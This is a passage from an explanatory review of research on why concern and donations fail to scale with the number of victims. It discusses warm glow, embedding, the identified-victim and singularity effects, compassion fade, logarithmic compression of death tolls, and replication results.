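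The form of payment matters too. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (Guagnano, Dietz and Stern, 1994) found that a psychological model of altruism explained what people would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. This suggests that people do not think of taxes as gifts. In the bird survey, the payment was to come through higher prices, which also offer little of the satisfaction of giving, but people's offers still hardly changed with the number of birds.

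Warm glow is real, at least in the laboratory. Crumpler and Grossman (2008) let participants divide money between themselves and a charity, but fixed the total it would receive, so the experimenters gave a dollar less for every dollar a participant gave. Although giving therefore did nothing for the charity, about 57% of participants gave, and the average gift was about 20% of their money.

Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) varied how much a charity received from others to separate warm glow, the satisfaction of giving, from concern for results. Someone who cares only about the total the charity receives should give less as others give more, while someone who cares only about the act of giving has no reason to change. Participants' responses fitted a mix of the two motives, but warm glow was weak and concern for results explained most of the giving. The experiment did not test whether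 people who feel more warm glow are less sensitive to the number of victims.

Nunes and Schokkaert (2001), in *Warm Glow and Embedding in Contingent Valuation*, came closer to testing this. They surveyed 1,678 Portuguese households about protecting a natural park from tourist development. Separate groups offered an average of 9,800 escudos for its wilderness areas, 7,600 for its recreation areas and 9,300 for both, so the survey failed the scope test. Nunes and Schokkaert also calculated a warm-glow score from respondents' agreement with 26 statements, such as "I am happy with myself whenever I give a financial contribution" to a national campaign.

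People with higher scores offered more for all three programs. Nunes and Schokkaert then estimated what each respondent would have offered with the lowest possible score. These "dry" offers were lower, and they passed both the scope test and the adding-up test.

The support this result gives the warm-glow explanation depends on a fragile estimate. In Nunes and Schokkaert's model, a given change in the warm-glow score changes offers by a percentage. Lowering the score by two standard deviations would cut offers by 66% for wilderness and 59% for recreation, but by only 38% for both together. The combined program ends up with the highest offer because of this smaller cut. Yet their test found no significant difference between the effects of warm glow on the three programs. If the effects are equal, removing warm glow shrinks all three offers by the same proportion and cannot make them more sensitive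 to scope. Nunes and Schokkaert called the results for the dry offers provisional.

### Income, substitutes and disbelief

Many economists doubt that embedding needs a psychological explanation. Randall and Hoehn (1993), in *Embedding Effects in Contingent Valuation*, argue that the value of anything depends on what else a person already has and has already paid for. They used data on household spending in the Dominican Republic to simulate the effect of cheaper food. An 80% cut in the price of rice was worth 23.3 pesos to a household if it came first, but 14.8 pesos if it came after similar cuts for nine other food groups, an embedding effect of 36% in ordinary shopping.

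People valued rescue equipment almost 90% less after considering only two broader goods. Randall and Hoehn argue that survey respondents have little time to rethink their spending, so they may draw on a small budget that runs out quickly. The procedure also explains much of the drop. People who offered $136 for environmental services had to divide it among seven kinds of service, including disaster preparedness, parks, wildlife and clean air. An equal split would have given disaster preparedness $19, less than the $29 they gave it.

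It is harder to explain why people offered no more for environmental services than others did for rescue equipment alone. A very tight budget could produce this result, because people would spend all of it on whichever good they were asked about first. But *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments whose results were generally inconsistent with budget limits, warm glow and the contribution hypothesis. Baron and Greene favored a prominence explanation, in which people answer mainly according to how important the type of good is and give little weight to its quantity. This is close to the prototype explanation, but it does not require people to picture a particular example, such as a bird.

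Economists also point out that one protected lake may substitute for another, or that each additional lake may be worth less than the last. Diamond and colleagues tested this idea with wilderness areas. Some respondents valued one area assuming that one or two others were already safe. They offered as much as other people offered for the first area, so additional areas had apparently not lost their value. Yet people who valued three areas together offered little or no more than people who valued one, and diminishing value cannot explain both results.

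In other cases people may have good reasons not to pay for more. Thomas Heberlein and colleagues found that residents of northern Wisconsin would pay more to increase the local wolf population to 300 than to 800. Many feared that 800 wolves would threaten pets, livestock and deer. Neil Powe and Ian Bateman found that a survey can fail a scope test because respondents doubt that the larger project is realistic. Someone who thinks one program has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 animals and another has a 9% chance of saving 10,000 should offer the same amount for both.

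Doubts like these could also affect surveys about human lives, since a promise to save a million people is less believable than a promise to save a hundred. People might plausibly pay less for a program because they think it would lead to too many wolves, but not because they think it would save too many people.

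## Does concern fall as the number of victims rises?

Concern sometimes falls when the number of victims rises from one to two or eight. In several experiments, people gave less to a group of children than to one child, mostly when they could see the children's faces and read their names. But none of these experiments tested whether concern keeps falling as the number of victims reaches the thousands or millions.

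A fall in concern is also harder to explain than a flat response. Someone who decides what to give by picturing a typical sick child should offer the same amount for eight children as for one, not less.

### Identification, singleness and number

Victims can differ in three ways that are easy to confuse. They may be identified or anonymous, alone or in a group, and in a small group or a very large one. Strangers sent over $700,000 to "Baby Jessica", who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. She was both identified and alone, so her case cannot show which of these moved people to give.

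Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, varied only whether the victim had already been chosen. In a laboratory game, participants who had kept their money could share it with someone who had lost theirs. They knew this person only by a number, and they gave more if the person had already been selected than if the selection was about to happen. In a field experiment, people gave more to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses, when they read that a needy family "has been selected" rather than "will be selected". Nobody learned which family it was, so identification raised donations even without a name or a face.

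A better-known experiment varied many more things at once. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to complete an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. One version showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and said the money would go to her. The other gave statistics, such as the more than 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food immediately. Among participants who had not first read a lesson about this effect, the average donation was $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 for the statistical victims. A later experiment with new participants found a similar gap, with averages of $2.38 and $1.14.

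Rokia was identified, alone and vividly described, while the other victims were anonymous and numbered in the millions. Her story clearly raised more money, but the experiment cannot show whether people would have cared less about her if she had been one of two victims, or more about a smaller anonymous group.

### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, separated the effect of identifying victims from the effect of there being only one. Students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem read that a drug costing 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) would save either one sick child or a group of eight. Some students read only that the children were ill, while others also saw their ages, names and photographs. The photographs of single children came from the group portrait, so the same faces appeared in the single-child and group versions.

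A companion paper, Kogut and Ritov's *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), repeated the comparison with real money. It also included an experiment about gifted children from poor families who needed funding for a study program. The table gives the average amounts in shekels.

| Experiment | One child, identified | One child, unidentified | Eight children, identified | Eight children, unidentified |
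|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick children, hypothetical money, first study | 83.90 | 47.17 | 43.48 | 44.11 |
| Sick children, hypothetical money, second study | 52.90 | 36.10 | 29.90 | 45.40 |
| Sick children, real money | 10.71 | 6.59 | 5.03 | 8.17 |
| Gifted children from poor families, hypothetical money | 79.58 | 20.51 | 33.04 | 71.96 |

Students offered roughly twice as much for one identified child as for eight identified children. But when the children were anonymous, the group received about as much as the single child, or more. Increasing the number of victims therefore did not reduce concern in general. Identification raised giving for one child but not for a group, a pattern known as the singularity effect.

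The photograph seems to have mattered. The first study also had versions that gave only the children's ages, or their ages and names. Students offered significantly more for a single identified child than for an anonymous one only when they also saw a photograph.

In the real-money result, the difference between one identified child and eight was large (d of about 0.9), but each group had only 31 students, so the true difference could be much smaller.

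Kogut and Ritov tested two practical reasons for favoring the single child. The first was that students might have thought the single child needed their help more, because eight families can share a bill that one family must pay alone. But another 166 students rated the chance of raising the money as about the same in all four versions. The second was the difference in cost per child. When the researchers made that cost equal, students still offered more for one child (38.62 shekels) than for eight (27.85).

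The preference for the single child also depended on seeing that child alone, since most students favored the group when they had to choose. Other students saw one child and a group of seven side by side and could give to both. They divided their money almost evenly and gave 5.49 shekels in total, while students who saw only the single child gave 9.50. Seeing both cases together removed the single child's advantage but did not increase donations to the group.

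### From one child to two

The experiments with eight children do not show at what number the decline begins. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) reports a study that asked 208 Swedish students how much of 70 crowns they would give to Rokia, to a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or to both. All the students saw photographs and names. They offered an average of 37.7 crowns for one child and 26.3 for two.

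The difference was smaller with real money. Another 168 students, who had just earned 70 crowns, gave 24.5 crowns to one child and 21.5 to two. The reported significance (p < 0.05) depends on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.10, so this is weak evidence that real donations begin to fall with the second child.

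In the second study, 107 students made donation decisions about one, two and eight identified children, knowing that the researchers would pick one of their decisions at random and carry it out. Every student responded to all three group sizes, but in separate blocks rather than side by side. The average donations were 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 crowns. The decline was statistically clear but modest, as students gave about 14% less to eight children than to one.

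In a fourth study, which concerned deaths instead of donations, Västfjäll and colleagues asked 559 students in Oregon to choose between two responses to a toxic train accident. Option A carried equal chances of 60 deaths and 40 deaths. Option B carried a 50% chance of 150 deaths, and its better outcome was either no deaths or the deaths of one, two or three named engineers, depending on the version. About half the students chose B when its better outcome was no deaths, but only 34% did when it was one named death, 33% when it was two and 40% when it was three.

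Västfjäll and colleagues interpret the sharp drop as a strong reaction to one identified victim. But the single death also removed any chance that everyone would survive, which many students had given as their reason for choosing B. The study did not include a version with one anonymous death, which would have separated the two explanations. The rise from 33% to 40% was not statistically significant, so the study gives little evidence that concern fell as the number of named victims grew.

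### Which feelings lead people to give?

Most explanations of these results begin with emotion, but the emotion that matters differs between experiments. In Kogut and Ritov's second study, students felt more distress, meaning worry and sadness, about a single identified child than about any other victims. Distress also correlated with the amount they offered (r = 0.30). Sympathy and compassion did not vary in the same way and did not predict offers. The pattern held in another study of 78 students, who gave 6.37 shekels of real money to one identified child and 3.22 to eight.

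Sympathy may still motivate giving, even though this finding might suggest that people give to relieve their own distress instead. In the experiment with gifted children, Kogut and Ritov measured only sympathy and found that it predicted offers, with a correlation of 0.47. They noted that students rated their sympathy after deciding what to give, which may have strengthened the correlation.

Västfjäll and colleagues found instead that giving was associated with positive feelings. In the second study, electrodes recorded activity in the cheek muscles used for smiling while students looked at the photographs. Activity was much higher for one child (0.41 on a standardized scale) than for two (0.12) or eight (0.09). Greater activity was associated with larger donations, especially for a single child. Activity in a muscle linked to frowning did not change significantly with the number of children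 and did not explain the donations.

The researchers suggest that people smile at a starving child out of compassion or because they expect the warm glow of helping, but measuring muscle activity cannot distinguish between the two. In the first study, students rated their feelings about donating rather than about the children, so those who gave more may have felt better about what they gave.

Small and colleagues found no significant difference in how upset, sympathetic or touched people felt about Rokia and about the famine statistics, although people donated more than twice as much to Rokia. Feelings predicted donations more strongly for Rokia, so people may have had similar feelings in both cases but relied on them more when deciding whether to help one girl.

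### Attention and a coherent impression

Attention may explain why one face produces a stronger response than several. Dickert and Slovic, in *Attentional mechanisms in the generation of sympathy*, found that people felt more sympathy for a child while looking directly at the child than when judging from memory. They felt less sympathy when other children were shown at the same time. On this account, people who see eight photographs divide their attention among them, and no child becomes as vivid as one shown alone.

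A related explanation is that people form a more coherent impression of one person than of a group. Psychologists David Hamilton and Steven Sherman argued that we expect an individual's traits and actions to fit together, so we think harder about new information about them and connect it to what we already know. We do this less for groups. This would explain why a name and photograph increased offers for one child but not for eight.

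If the response depends on coherence, presenting several children as a unit should restore it. Västfjäll and colleagues tested this in their third study, which asked 131 students about hypothetical donations. Offers fell from 31.8 crowns for one child to 25.9 for two unrelated children and 20.0 for eight. When the researchers described the children as a family and showed them in one photograph, offers were 32.9 crowns for two and 32.1 for eight.

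The shared photograph is unlikely to be the whole reason, since Kogut and Ritov's eight children also appeared together and still received less than a single child did. Family membership may have made the children seem like a unit, but it may also have made them seem needier. Students rated the need of the eight siblings at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for the eight unrelated children. Grouping the children prevented the decline, but even the family of eight drew no more money than a single child.

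In *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*, Ye, Heldmann and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 21 people as they listened to 20 radio-style news stories about either one person or many. Some stories were distressing and others were neutral, such as one about a museum guide copying artwork. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region associated with taking another person's perspective, responded more strongly to stories about one person than to stories about many, whether the stories were distressing or neutral. The right anterior insula, which researchers associate with sharing other people's feelings, responded to the emotional content but not to the number of people.

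This supports the idea that it is easier to take the perspective of one person than of a group. However, Ye and colleagues did not measure donations, and a brain region's association with perspective-taking does not prove that these listeners were taking anyone's perspective. The stories about many people involved from 24 to 50,000 people, or unspecified "thousands". The study compared these stories with stories about one person, so it does not show that the response keeps falling as the number grows.

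### Do people hold back their compassion?

*Escaping Affect* (Cameron and Payne, 2011) argues instead that large groups could evoke strong compassion, but that people expect a group's needs to be costly or overwhelming and dampen their emotions in advance. In a preliminary study, 61 students rated helping eight children from Darfur as more expensive than helping one.

In the main experiment, 120 students saw one or eight of these children. Half knew that they would later be asked how much they would donate, and the others expected only to rate their feelings. Students who expected only to rate their feelings reported more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who expected the donation question reported slightly less for eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.28). Expecting this question thus removed the extra compassion for the group, but the experiment did not establish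 that compassion fell below the level for one child.

Cameron and Payne then told 60 students to expect a donation question and had them move a slider for a minute to show how upset they felt about one, four or eight children. Students who were good at managing their emotions felt less upset when there were more children, but those who had difficulty doing so showed no significant difference. Feelings about the larger groups did not rise and then fall, which suggests that the students who were good at this had prevented the emotion from developing. In a third experiment, students told to dampen their emotions felt less for the group than for one child, while students told to experience their emotions did not.

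The third experiment is good evidence that deliberately dampening emotion can reduce compassion for groups, but it is less certain that people usually do this on their own. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) repeated the first experiment with 1,177 people. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they had been warned about a donation question. However, the warning may have been a poor test of the theory, because 59% of those who did not receive it expected a request, compared with 67% of those who did.

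The brain-imaging results are hard to explain by dampening alone. Listeners' brains responded differently to one person than to many, even though nobody asked the listeners for help and the neutral stories contained no suffering to avoid. Both explanations could be partly right, if people find it harder to imagine a group and also avoid trying when they expect to be asked for money.

### A drop in the bucket

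People may also give less to a large group because their money seems unlikely to make a difference. This could partly explain why people gave more in response to Rokia's story than to the famine statistics, since a few dollars can help one girl but not feed 11 million people. When Small and colleagues added the statistics to Rokia's story, the average donation fell from $2.38 to $1.43, even though the money would still go to her.

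In *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013) distinguish this sensitivity to proportions from the effect of identifying a victim. They argue that knowing about people one cannot help is no reason to give less to the people one can help.

The feeling that one's help is too small a part of what is needed is a poor explanation for the results of the experiments with small groups. The drug in Kogut and Ritov's studies would save either all eight children or none, so the proportion saved was the same as for one child. In the Swedish study with hypothetical money, students rated a donation as slightly less likely to make a real difference for two children than for one (4.1 against 4.4 out of 5), but these ratings did not explain the difference in their offers. Cameron and Payne found no significant difference in how effective students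 thought their help would be.

### When the effect appears

The singularity effect in giving seems to occur only when the victim is in need. When Kogut and Ritov did not say that the gifted children were poor, students offered 26.58 shekels for one identified child and 18.70 for eight, and identification made no significant difference. Perspective-taking alone does not explain this well, because the brain-imaging study found a stronger response to one person even in neutral stories. Taking someone's perspective may lead people to give only when that person needs help.

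Group membership may also matter. The sick children in the Israeli experiments belonged to the same society as the students, and Kogut and Ritov suggested that the effect might not extend to outsiders. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, a large replication, did not reproduce the original pattern but did find that people favored victims from their own group. However, Swedish students gave less to two African children than to one, so the effect does not require donors and victims to belong to the same group.

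Donors' values may also change the result. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, compared people from Bedouin and Western Israeli cultures. Those with collectivist values, which emphasize interdependence, were more likely to give similar amounts to one child and to eight. Giving similar amounts is still scope insensitive, even though donations don't fall as the number of victims rises.

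Real money does not consistently remove the effect. Israeli students gave about half as much to eight identified children as to one, whether the money was real or hypothetical. In Sweden, the drop from one child to two was 30% with hypothetical money but only 12% with real money. Participants in these real-money experiments were mostly giving away small sums they had just received, so the results may not generalize well to larger sacrifices from their own savings.

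Donors gave more than $4 billion after Hurricane Katrina, which seems to contradict the idea that people stop caring about large groups. But the total does not show how people respond to the number of victims, because nobody knows what donors would have given if the hurricane had killed ten times as many people, or a tenth as many. Västfjäll and colleagues note that the hurricane's economic cost was more than $250 billion. They also point out that news coverage of major disasters includes vivid stories about individual victims, and that donors have days to think instead of a few minutes.

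## Does the mind compress large numbers?

People may react less to each additional death as the total rises because the mind perceives numbers of lives as it perceives light, where adding a lamp makes less difference in a bright room than in a dark one. Unlike the explanations based on emotion, this one applies even when people see only figures. But the strength of the effect depends so much on how researchers present the numbers that a fixed limit of perception is unlikely to be the main cause.

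### What the formulas imply for one more death

The formula for Weber's law is:

Δs = k × s

where Δs is the smallest noticeable change in an amount s. Suppose k is 10%. Someone who hears of 10 deaths could then notice one more. At 10,000 deaths it would take another 1,000, and at 10 million deaths another million. The law describes what people can detect, and it does not say how bad any number of deaths seems.

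Fechner's law does assign a strength to the response:

p = k × ln(s)

On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 10 deaths to 20 feels as large as a rise from 10 million to 20 million. The formula fails at zero, because preventing the last death would have infinite value. A common fix is to add one to every count.

Stevens' power law, p = k × s^β, avoids this problem and can describe mild or severe compression, depending on the exponent β.

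The fourth formula comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not as totals. A common version gives a gain of x the value x^α and a loss of x the value −λx^α. An α below 1 flattens both curves as x grows, and a λ above 1 makes losses weigh more than equal gains. Tversky and Kahneman later estimated an α of 0.88 from choices about money.

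The table compares how much one more death adds at three death tolls, with its effect at 10 deaths set to 1.

| Rule | At 10 deaths | At 10,000 deaths | At 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value for every life | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prospect theory, exponent 0.88 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Stevens, exponent 0.32 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.00009 |
| Fechner | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

All three curves flatten, but by very different amounts. At 10 million deaths, one more death keeps about a fifth of its effect under prospect theory's exponent for money, and about a millionth under Fechner's law. The claim that the mind compresses large numbers therefore predicts very little until the exponent is measured.

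The measurements vary too. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) report that the exponent of 0.32 for war deaths rose to 0.99, almost proportional, when casualties in the same experiments were expressed as deaths per day instead of per war. Dyer and Kolic used tweets from the pandemic to estimate statistically significant exponents between 0.085 and 0.36 for different countries. At 0.085, attention to death rises by only 22% when daily deaths rise tenfold. However, how much people tweet about a death may not reflect how much they think it matters.

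### Aid for a small camp or a large one

In the summer of 1994, after more than a million Rwandans had fled into Zaire, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 economics undergraduates to imagine being an official in a small developing country. The students compared four programs that cost about the same. One would repair roads and another would create jobs. The other two would each provide clean water to save 4,500 refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000.

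The students compared each refugee program with the road program and the jobs program, but never with the other refugee program. They used a scale from −6 to +6, on which positive numbers meant a preference for the refugee program. The average was 0.45 for the small camp, a slight preference for helping the refugees, and −0.20 for the large one, a slight preference for roads and jobs. The difference is modest for a 13-point scale but statistically significant (p < 0.01).

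When asked directly which camp was the better place to save lives, 44% of the students chose the small camp, 14% chose the large one and 42% had no preference. The 22 students who said the two were equally good had still, as a group, rated the small-camp program higher when it appeared beside roads or jobs, although with so few people the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

The 4,500 refugees make up 41% of the small camp and 1.8% of the large one. On a compressed scale, saving them counts for more in the small camp, and how much more depends on the scale. If everyone in each camp would otherwise die, which the questionnaire did not say, the program cuts the death toll from 11,000 to 6,500 or from 250,000 to 245,500. On a logarithmic scale, the first cut is ln(11,000/6,500) = 0.526 and the second is ln(250,000/245,500) = 0.018, so the first is about 29 times as large.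 On a power scale, it is about 10 times as large with an exponent of 0.32 and only 1.5 times as large with an exponent of 0.88.

Prospect theory predicts this only if people think of the rescue as reducing a loss. If they instead take all the deaths as given and count each survivor as a gain, saving 4,500 people is the same gain in both camps.

Students might also have had practical reasons to avoid the large camp. Desperate people could riot over scarce water, or survivors could catch the disease again in a bigger crowd. Only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned contagion, several of them as a reason to help the large camp.

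A second study gave 162 University of Oregon students eight more detailed scenarios to judge one at a time. In each, a small country could send a plane with water-purification equipment that would keep about 1,500 disease victims in a camp alive each day. The scenarios differed in the size of the camp, how much of its need other countries were already meeting, and whether the equipment was certain to work or had only a 60% chance of working.

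On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated the benefit of sending the plane at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would send it in 93% of the small-camp cases and 59% of the large-camp cases. The unreliable equipment, which would save 40% fewer people on average, lowered the rated benefit only from 5.67 to 5.33. Camp size, which had no effect on the number saved, changed the ratings more than five times as much.

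A check showed that 60% of the students understood that the plane would save the same number of people in a large camp as in a small one. Another 23% thought it would save substantially more in a large camp, and 17% thought it would save more in a small one. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues excluded the last group, because those students might have preferred small camps simply to save more lives.

### How many lives justify a grant?

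In the third study, the grant experiment, 165 Oregon students named the smallest number of lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. They answered on separate pages for three diseases, which had killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people in the previous year.

If only the number of lives matters, students should give the same answer for all three diseases. Of the students, 28% did, 65% demanded more lives as the disease became deadlier, and 7% followed no consistent pattern. Among the 65%, the median answer was 9,000 lives for the least deadly disease, 60,000 for the middle one and 100,000 for the deadliest. The 9,000 and 100,000 figures are often quoted, but they leave out the other 35% of students.

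The median answers in the larger group of students imply that they would spend up to about $1,100 per life saved on the disease that killed 15,000 people, but only $100 on the one that killed 290,000. Students who gave the same answer for every disease set by far the lowest bar for funding, with a median of 100 lives, or $100,000 per life.

The same students then learned what each treatment would achieve and ranked the three side by side:

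| Deaths before treatment | Deaths after treatment | Lives saved | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67% |
| 160,000 | 145,000 | 15,000 | 9% |
| 290,000 | 270,000 | 20,000 | 7% |

This time 60% ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, 16% by the share saved, and 24% in some other order. A logarithmic scale, or a power law with an exponent of 0.32, would put the treatment that saves 10,000 people first. An exponent of 0.88, which compresses the numbers less, would put the one that saves 20,000 first, as most of the students did.

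### Perceiving the number or valuing it

Compression could occur when people take in a number, or later, when they decide how much it matters. Someone with only a vague sense of the difference between a million and a billion lives may be indifferent between them without believing that the extra lives are worth less. Someone else may understand both numbers and still care little about the difference.

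Research on number perception suggests that the mind compresses numbers to some extent, though not along one universal curve. In 2008 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues reported that the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words, spaced quantities roughly logarithmically when they placed them on a line, even quantities from 1 to 10. American adults spaced number words evenly, but their spacing became more logarithmic for groups of dots too large to count. This suggests that written numbers and schooling can replace an older, compressed sense of quantity, at least for small numbers.

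People make a different error with larger written numbers. In an experiment that David Landy and colleagues published in 2013, American adults placed numbers on a line from a thousand to a billion. One million belongs almost at the left end, about 0.1% of the way along. About half the participants spaced the numbers correctly, but nearly all the others put one million close to the middle.

Although this error looks logarithmic, the people who made it spaced numbers evenly within each half of the line. They would have put 500 million about three-quarters of the way along, whereas a logarithmic scale would put it at 95%. They seem to have treated "thousand", "million" and "billion" as evenly spaced steps. They also judged imaginary policies more favorably than the other participants did when those policies accomplished little.

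In 2022 Christina Boyce-Jacino and colleagues found that people distinguished better between cheap and expensive government programs when they saw the cost per person instead of a total in the millions or billions. If people did not care about the difference in cost, changing the units should not have helped.

Misperception is a poor explanation for the refugee-camp results, however. Nearly all the students in the first study recognized that both programs would save the same number of people, yet many still thought it was better to save those people in the small camp. In the grant study, ranking the treatments side by side led most students to follow the number of lives, which also suggests that they could tell the numbers apart. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues nevertheless described psychophysical numbing as ingrained in our cognitive and perceptual systems. Their results fit better with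 a problem in how people value lives, in which the size of the disaster distracts them from the number they could save.

### Preferring to save a larger share

People may have favored the small camp because the program would help a larger share of its residents. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* calls this pattern proportion dominance.

This is surprisingly hard to distinguish from a logarithmic scale. The value of saving n people out of N on such a scale is

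ln(N) − ln(N − n) = −ln(1 − n/N)

and the right-hand side contains only the share, n/N. A person with a perfectly logarithmic response to deaths and a person who cares only about percentages would therefore rank any two rescues in the same order, provided nobody has been saved yet.

The second camp study can distinguish between them because in half the scenarios other countries had already met much of the need. The table shows what the plane would add in each case.

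| Camp | Need met before and after | Share of all victims helped | Share of remaining victims helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, little earlier aid | 5% to 50% | 45% | 47% |
| Small, much earlier aid | 50% to 95% | 45% | 90% |
| Large, little earlier aid | 5% to 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Large, much earlier aid | 93% to 95% | 2% | 29% |

Someone who cares about the share of all victims saved should see no difference between the two large-camp rows. On a logarithmic scale, though, the final rescue counts about 16 times as much as the early one, because it saves a much larger share of the remaining victims.

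Students did rate aid as more beneficial when a camp was already close to meeting its need, but only by 5.73 to 5.27. Earlier aid had no significant effect on whether they would send the plane. They chose to send it in 77% of cases with much earlier aid and 75% with little. Camp size had a much larger effect on both answers. The share of all victims therefore explains most of the result, with a small additional preference for helping camps whose need was nearly met.

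Thinking in shares cannot be the whole explanation either. In the grant study, only 10% of students demanded the same share of lives for every disease, as a strict percentage rule would require. Most of the others demanded a smaller share for deadlier diseases. Among students who demanded more lives for deadlier diseases, the medians work out at 60%, 38% and 34% of the annual deaths, from the smallest disease to the largest. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues suggested that these students picked a reasonable percentage for the smallest disease and then adjusted it downward.

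A percentage also depends on which group people have in mind. Both camps were part of a crisis with more than a million refugees, and 4,500 is less than half of 1% of that total. If students had thought of all the refugees instead of a single camp, the two programs would have looked identical. A curve based on total deaths also depends on which group people consider, so neither explanation is complete without an account of how people choose that group.

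### Ranking a disaster against the ones people remember

Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed in 2009 that people have no built-in scale for deaths. In their account, people compare a death toll with others that come to mind. How shocking it seems depends on its rank, the share of remembered tolls that it equals or exceeds. *Searching Choices* (Moat, Olivola and colleagues, 2016) describes this account in detail.

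Suppose someone can recall ten deadly events, with 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 12, 15, 60, 300 and 5,000 deaths. A new disaster with 10 deaths exceeds five of them, so its rank is 0.5. If the toll rises to 20, the rank rises to 0.7. A disaster with 1,000 deaths has a rank of 0.9, and ten more deaths leave it at 0.9 because the person remembers no event with a toll between 1,000 and 1,010, not because they have a bias against large numbers.

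This produces diminishing sensitivity only if people mostly remember small tolls, so Olivola and Sagara looked for evidence that they do. They collected the death tolls of natural and industrial disasters from 2003 to 2007. They searched a Google archive of news headlines for phrases such as "10 people died" and "11 people died", and counted the articles for each number. Finally, they asked people to recall deadly events and estimate how many had died in each.

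All three sets roughly followed a power law, with many small tolls and very few large ones. Large disasters got more news coverage than their frequency alone would predict, but small tolls still made up most of the coverage. The curve in people's responses could therefore come from the distribution of death tolls in the world, as people encounter it through the news.

Unlike Weber's and Fechner's laws, the ranking account predicts that people who have encountered different disasters will have different curves. Olivola (British Academy Review, 2010) describes a survey that tested this in India, Indonesia, Japan and the United States. Sensitivity diminished more in Japan and the United States, where large-scale disasters are less common, than in India and Indonesia. This fits the account, since people who know of many events with thousands of deaths have more points of comparison at the upper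 end.

Olivola and Sagara inferred people's sensitivity to death tolls partly from their choices between risks. Suppose one option will certainly kill 100 people, while another has a 50% chance of killing 200 and a 50% chance of killing nobody. Someone who minds the second hundred deaths less than the first hundred will prefer the gamble. People in countries with more frequent mass deaths were less inclined to take such gambles.

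The four countries also differ in wealth, politics, news media and other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that remembered disasters cause the difference. An experiment by Olivola and Sagara supports the causal claim more directly. Participants made different choices about risks to life when the range of death tolls they saw was changed, which a fixed curve cannot explain.

The ranking account explains the refugee camp result less well. A person may not remember any disaster that killed between 6,500 and 11,000 people, or between 245,500 and 250,000. If so, saving 4,500 refugees would not change the rank of either disaster, and the two programs should seem equally good. The preference for the small camp makes more sense if people compare the number saved with the number in the camp, which the problem states.

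### What compression cannot explain

The flattest survey results are hard to explain by compression, because a compressed response should still rise as the number grows. If people valued birds on a logarithmic scale that begins at one bird, those who would pay $80 to save 2,000 should pay about $128 to save 200,000. The average offer for 200,000 in the bird survey was $88.

A limit on how strongly people can feel would help explain flat responses. *The Risks We Dread* describes two experiments in which people estimated how many deaths it would take to produce each of five levels of fear. In one of them, the median answers were 1, 5, 10, 25 and 100. The steps grow larger as fear increases, much as Fechner's law predicts. But most participants reached the highest level at 500 deaths or fewer, so on this scale a catastrophe that killed a million could not frighten them more. The researchers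 linked this limit to the number of people someone knows personally, which had a median of 77. However, any five-level scale has a maximum, so the limit may come from the scale rather than from people's feelings.

Ranking also has a ceiling, because a disaster deadlier than any a person remembers already has the highest possible rank. This ceiling could explain why two enormous disasters seem equally bad, but not why people would respond the same way to two tolls that rank far apart among those they remember.

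None of these accounts can explain an outright decline, since even a ceiling only stops the response from rising. With an exponent of 0.32, eight sick children should receive almost twice as much as one, but Israeli students gave eight identified children about half what they gave one.

The refugee-camp and grant studies do not provide evidence for such a fall. Participants saw saving a fixed number of lives as less valuable when the disaster was larger, but a person can think that and still consider the larger disaster much worse.

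## How well have the victim and numbing experiments replicated?

The claim that people respond more to one identified victim than to many victims has replicated poorly. In most large experiments since 2018, people have given about as much to a group as to a single person, and the average effect of identifying a victim is small or close to zero.

Those same results support the weaker claim that help does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, but Slovic's theory that feeling collapses as the numbers grow requires the stronger claim.

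### What the pooled studies show

A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, described in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, averaged the results of 41 comparisons from 22 experiments, giving more weight to larger studies. Each comparison was between an appeal with identified victims and an appeal with anonymous or statistical ones. The average correlation between identification and helping was .05, with a 95% confidence interval from .003 to .10. This is equivalent to a d of about 0.10, half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect.

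Lee and Feeley estimated that about 62% of the variation between comparisons reflected real differences rather than chance. The number of identified victims accounted for some of those differences. In the 33 comparisons that identified a single victim, the average correlation was .10, or a d of about 0.20. In the eight that identified a group, it was −.09, so identification may have reduced giving. This fits Kogut and Ritov's claim that identification helps only a single victim, but it is not an independent test, because Lee and Feeley included Kogut and Ritov's experiments.

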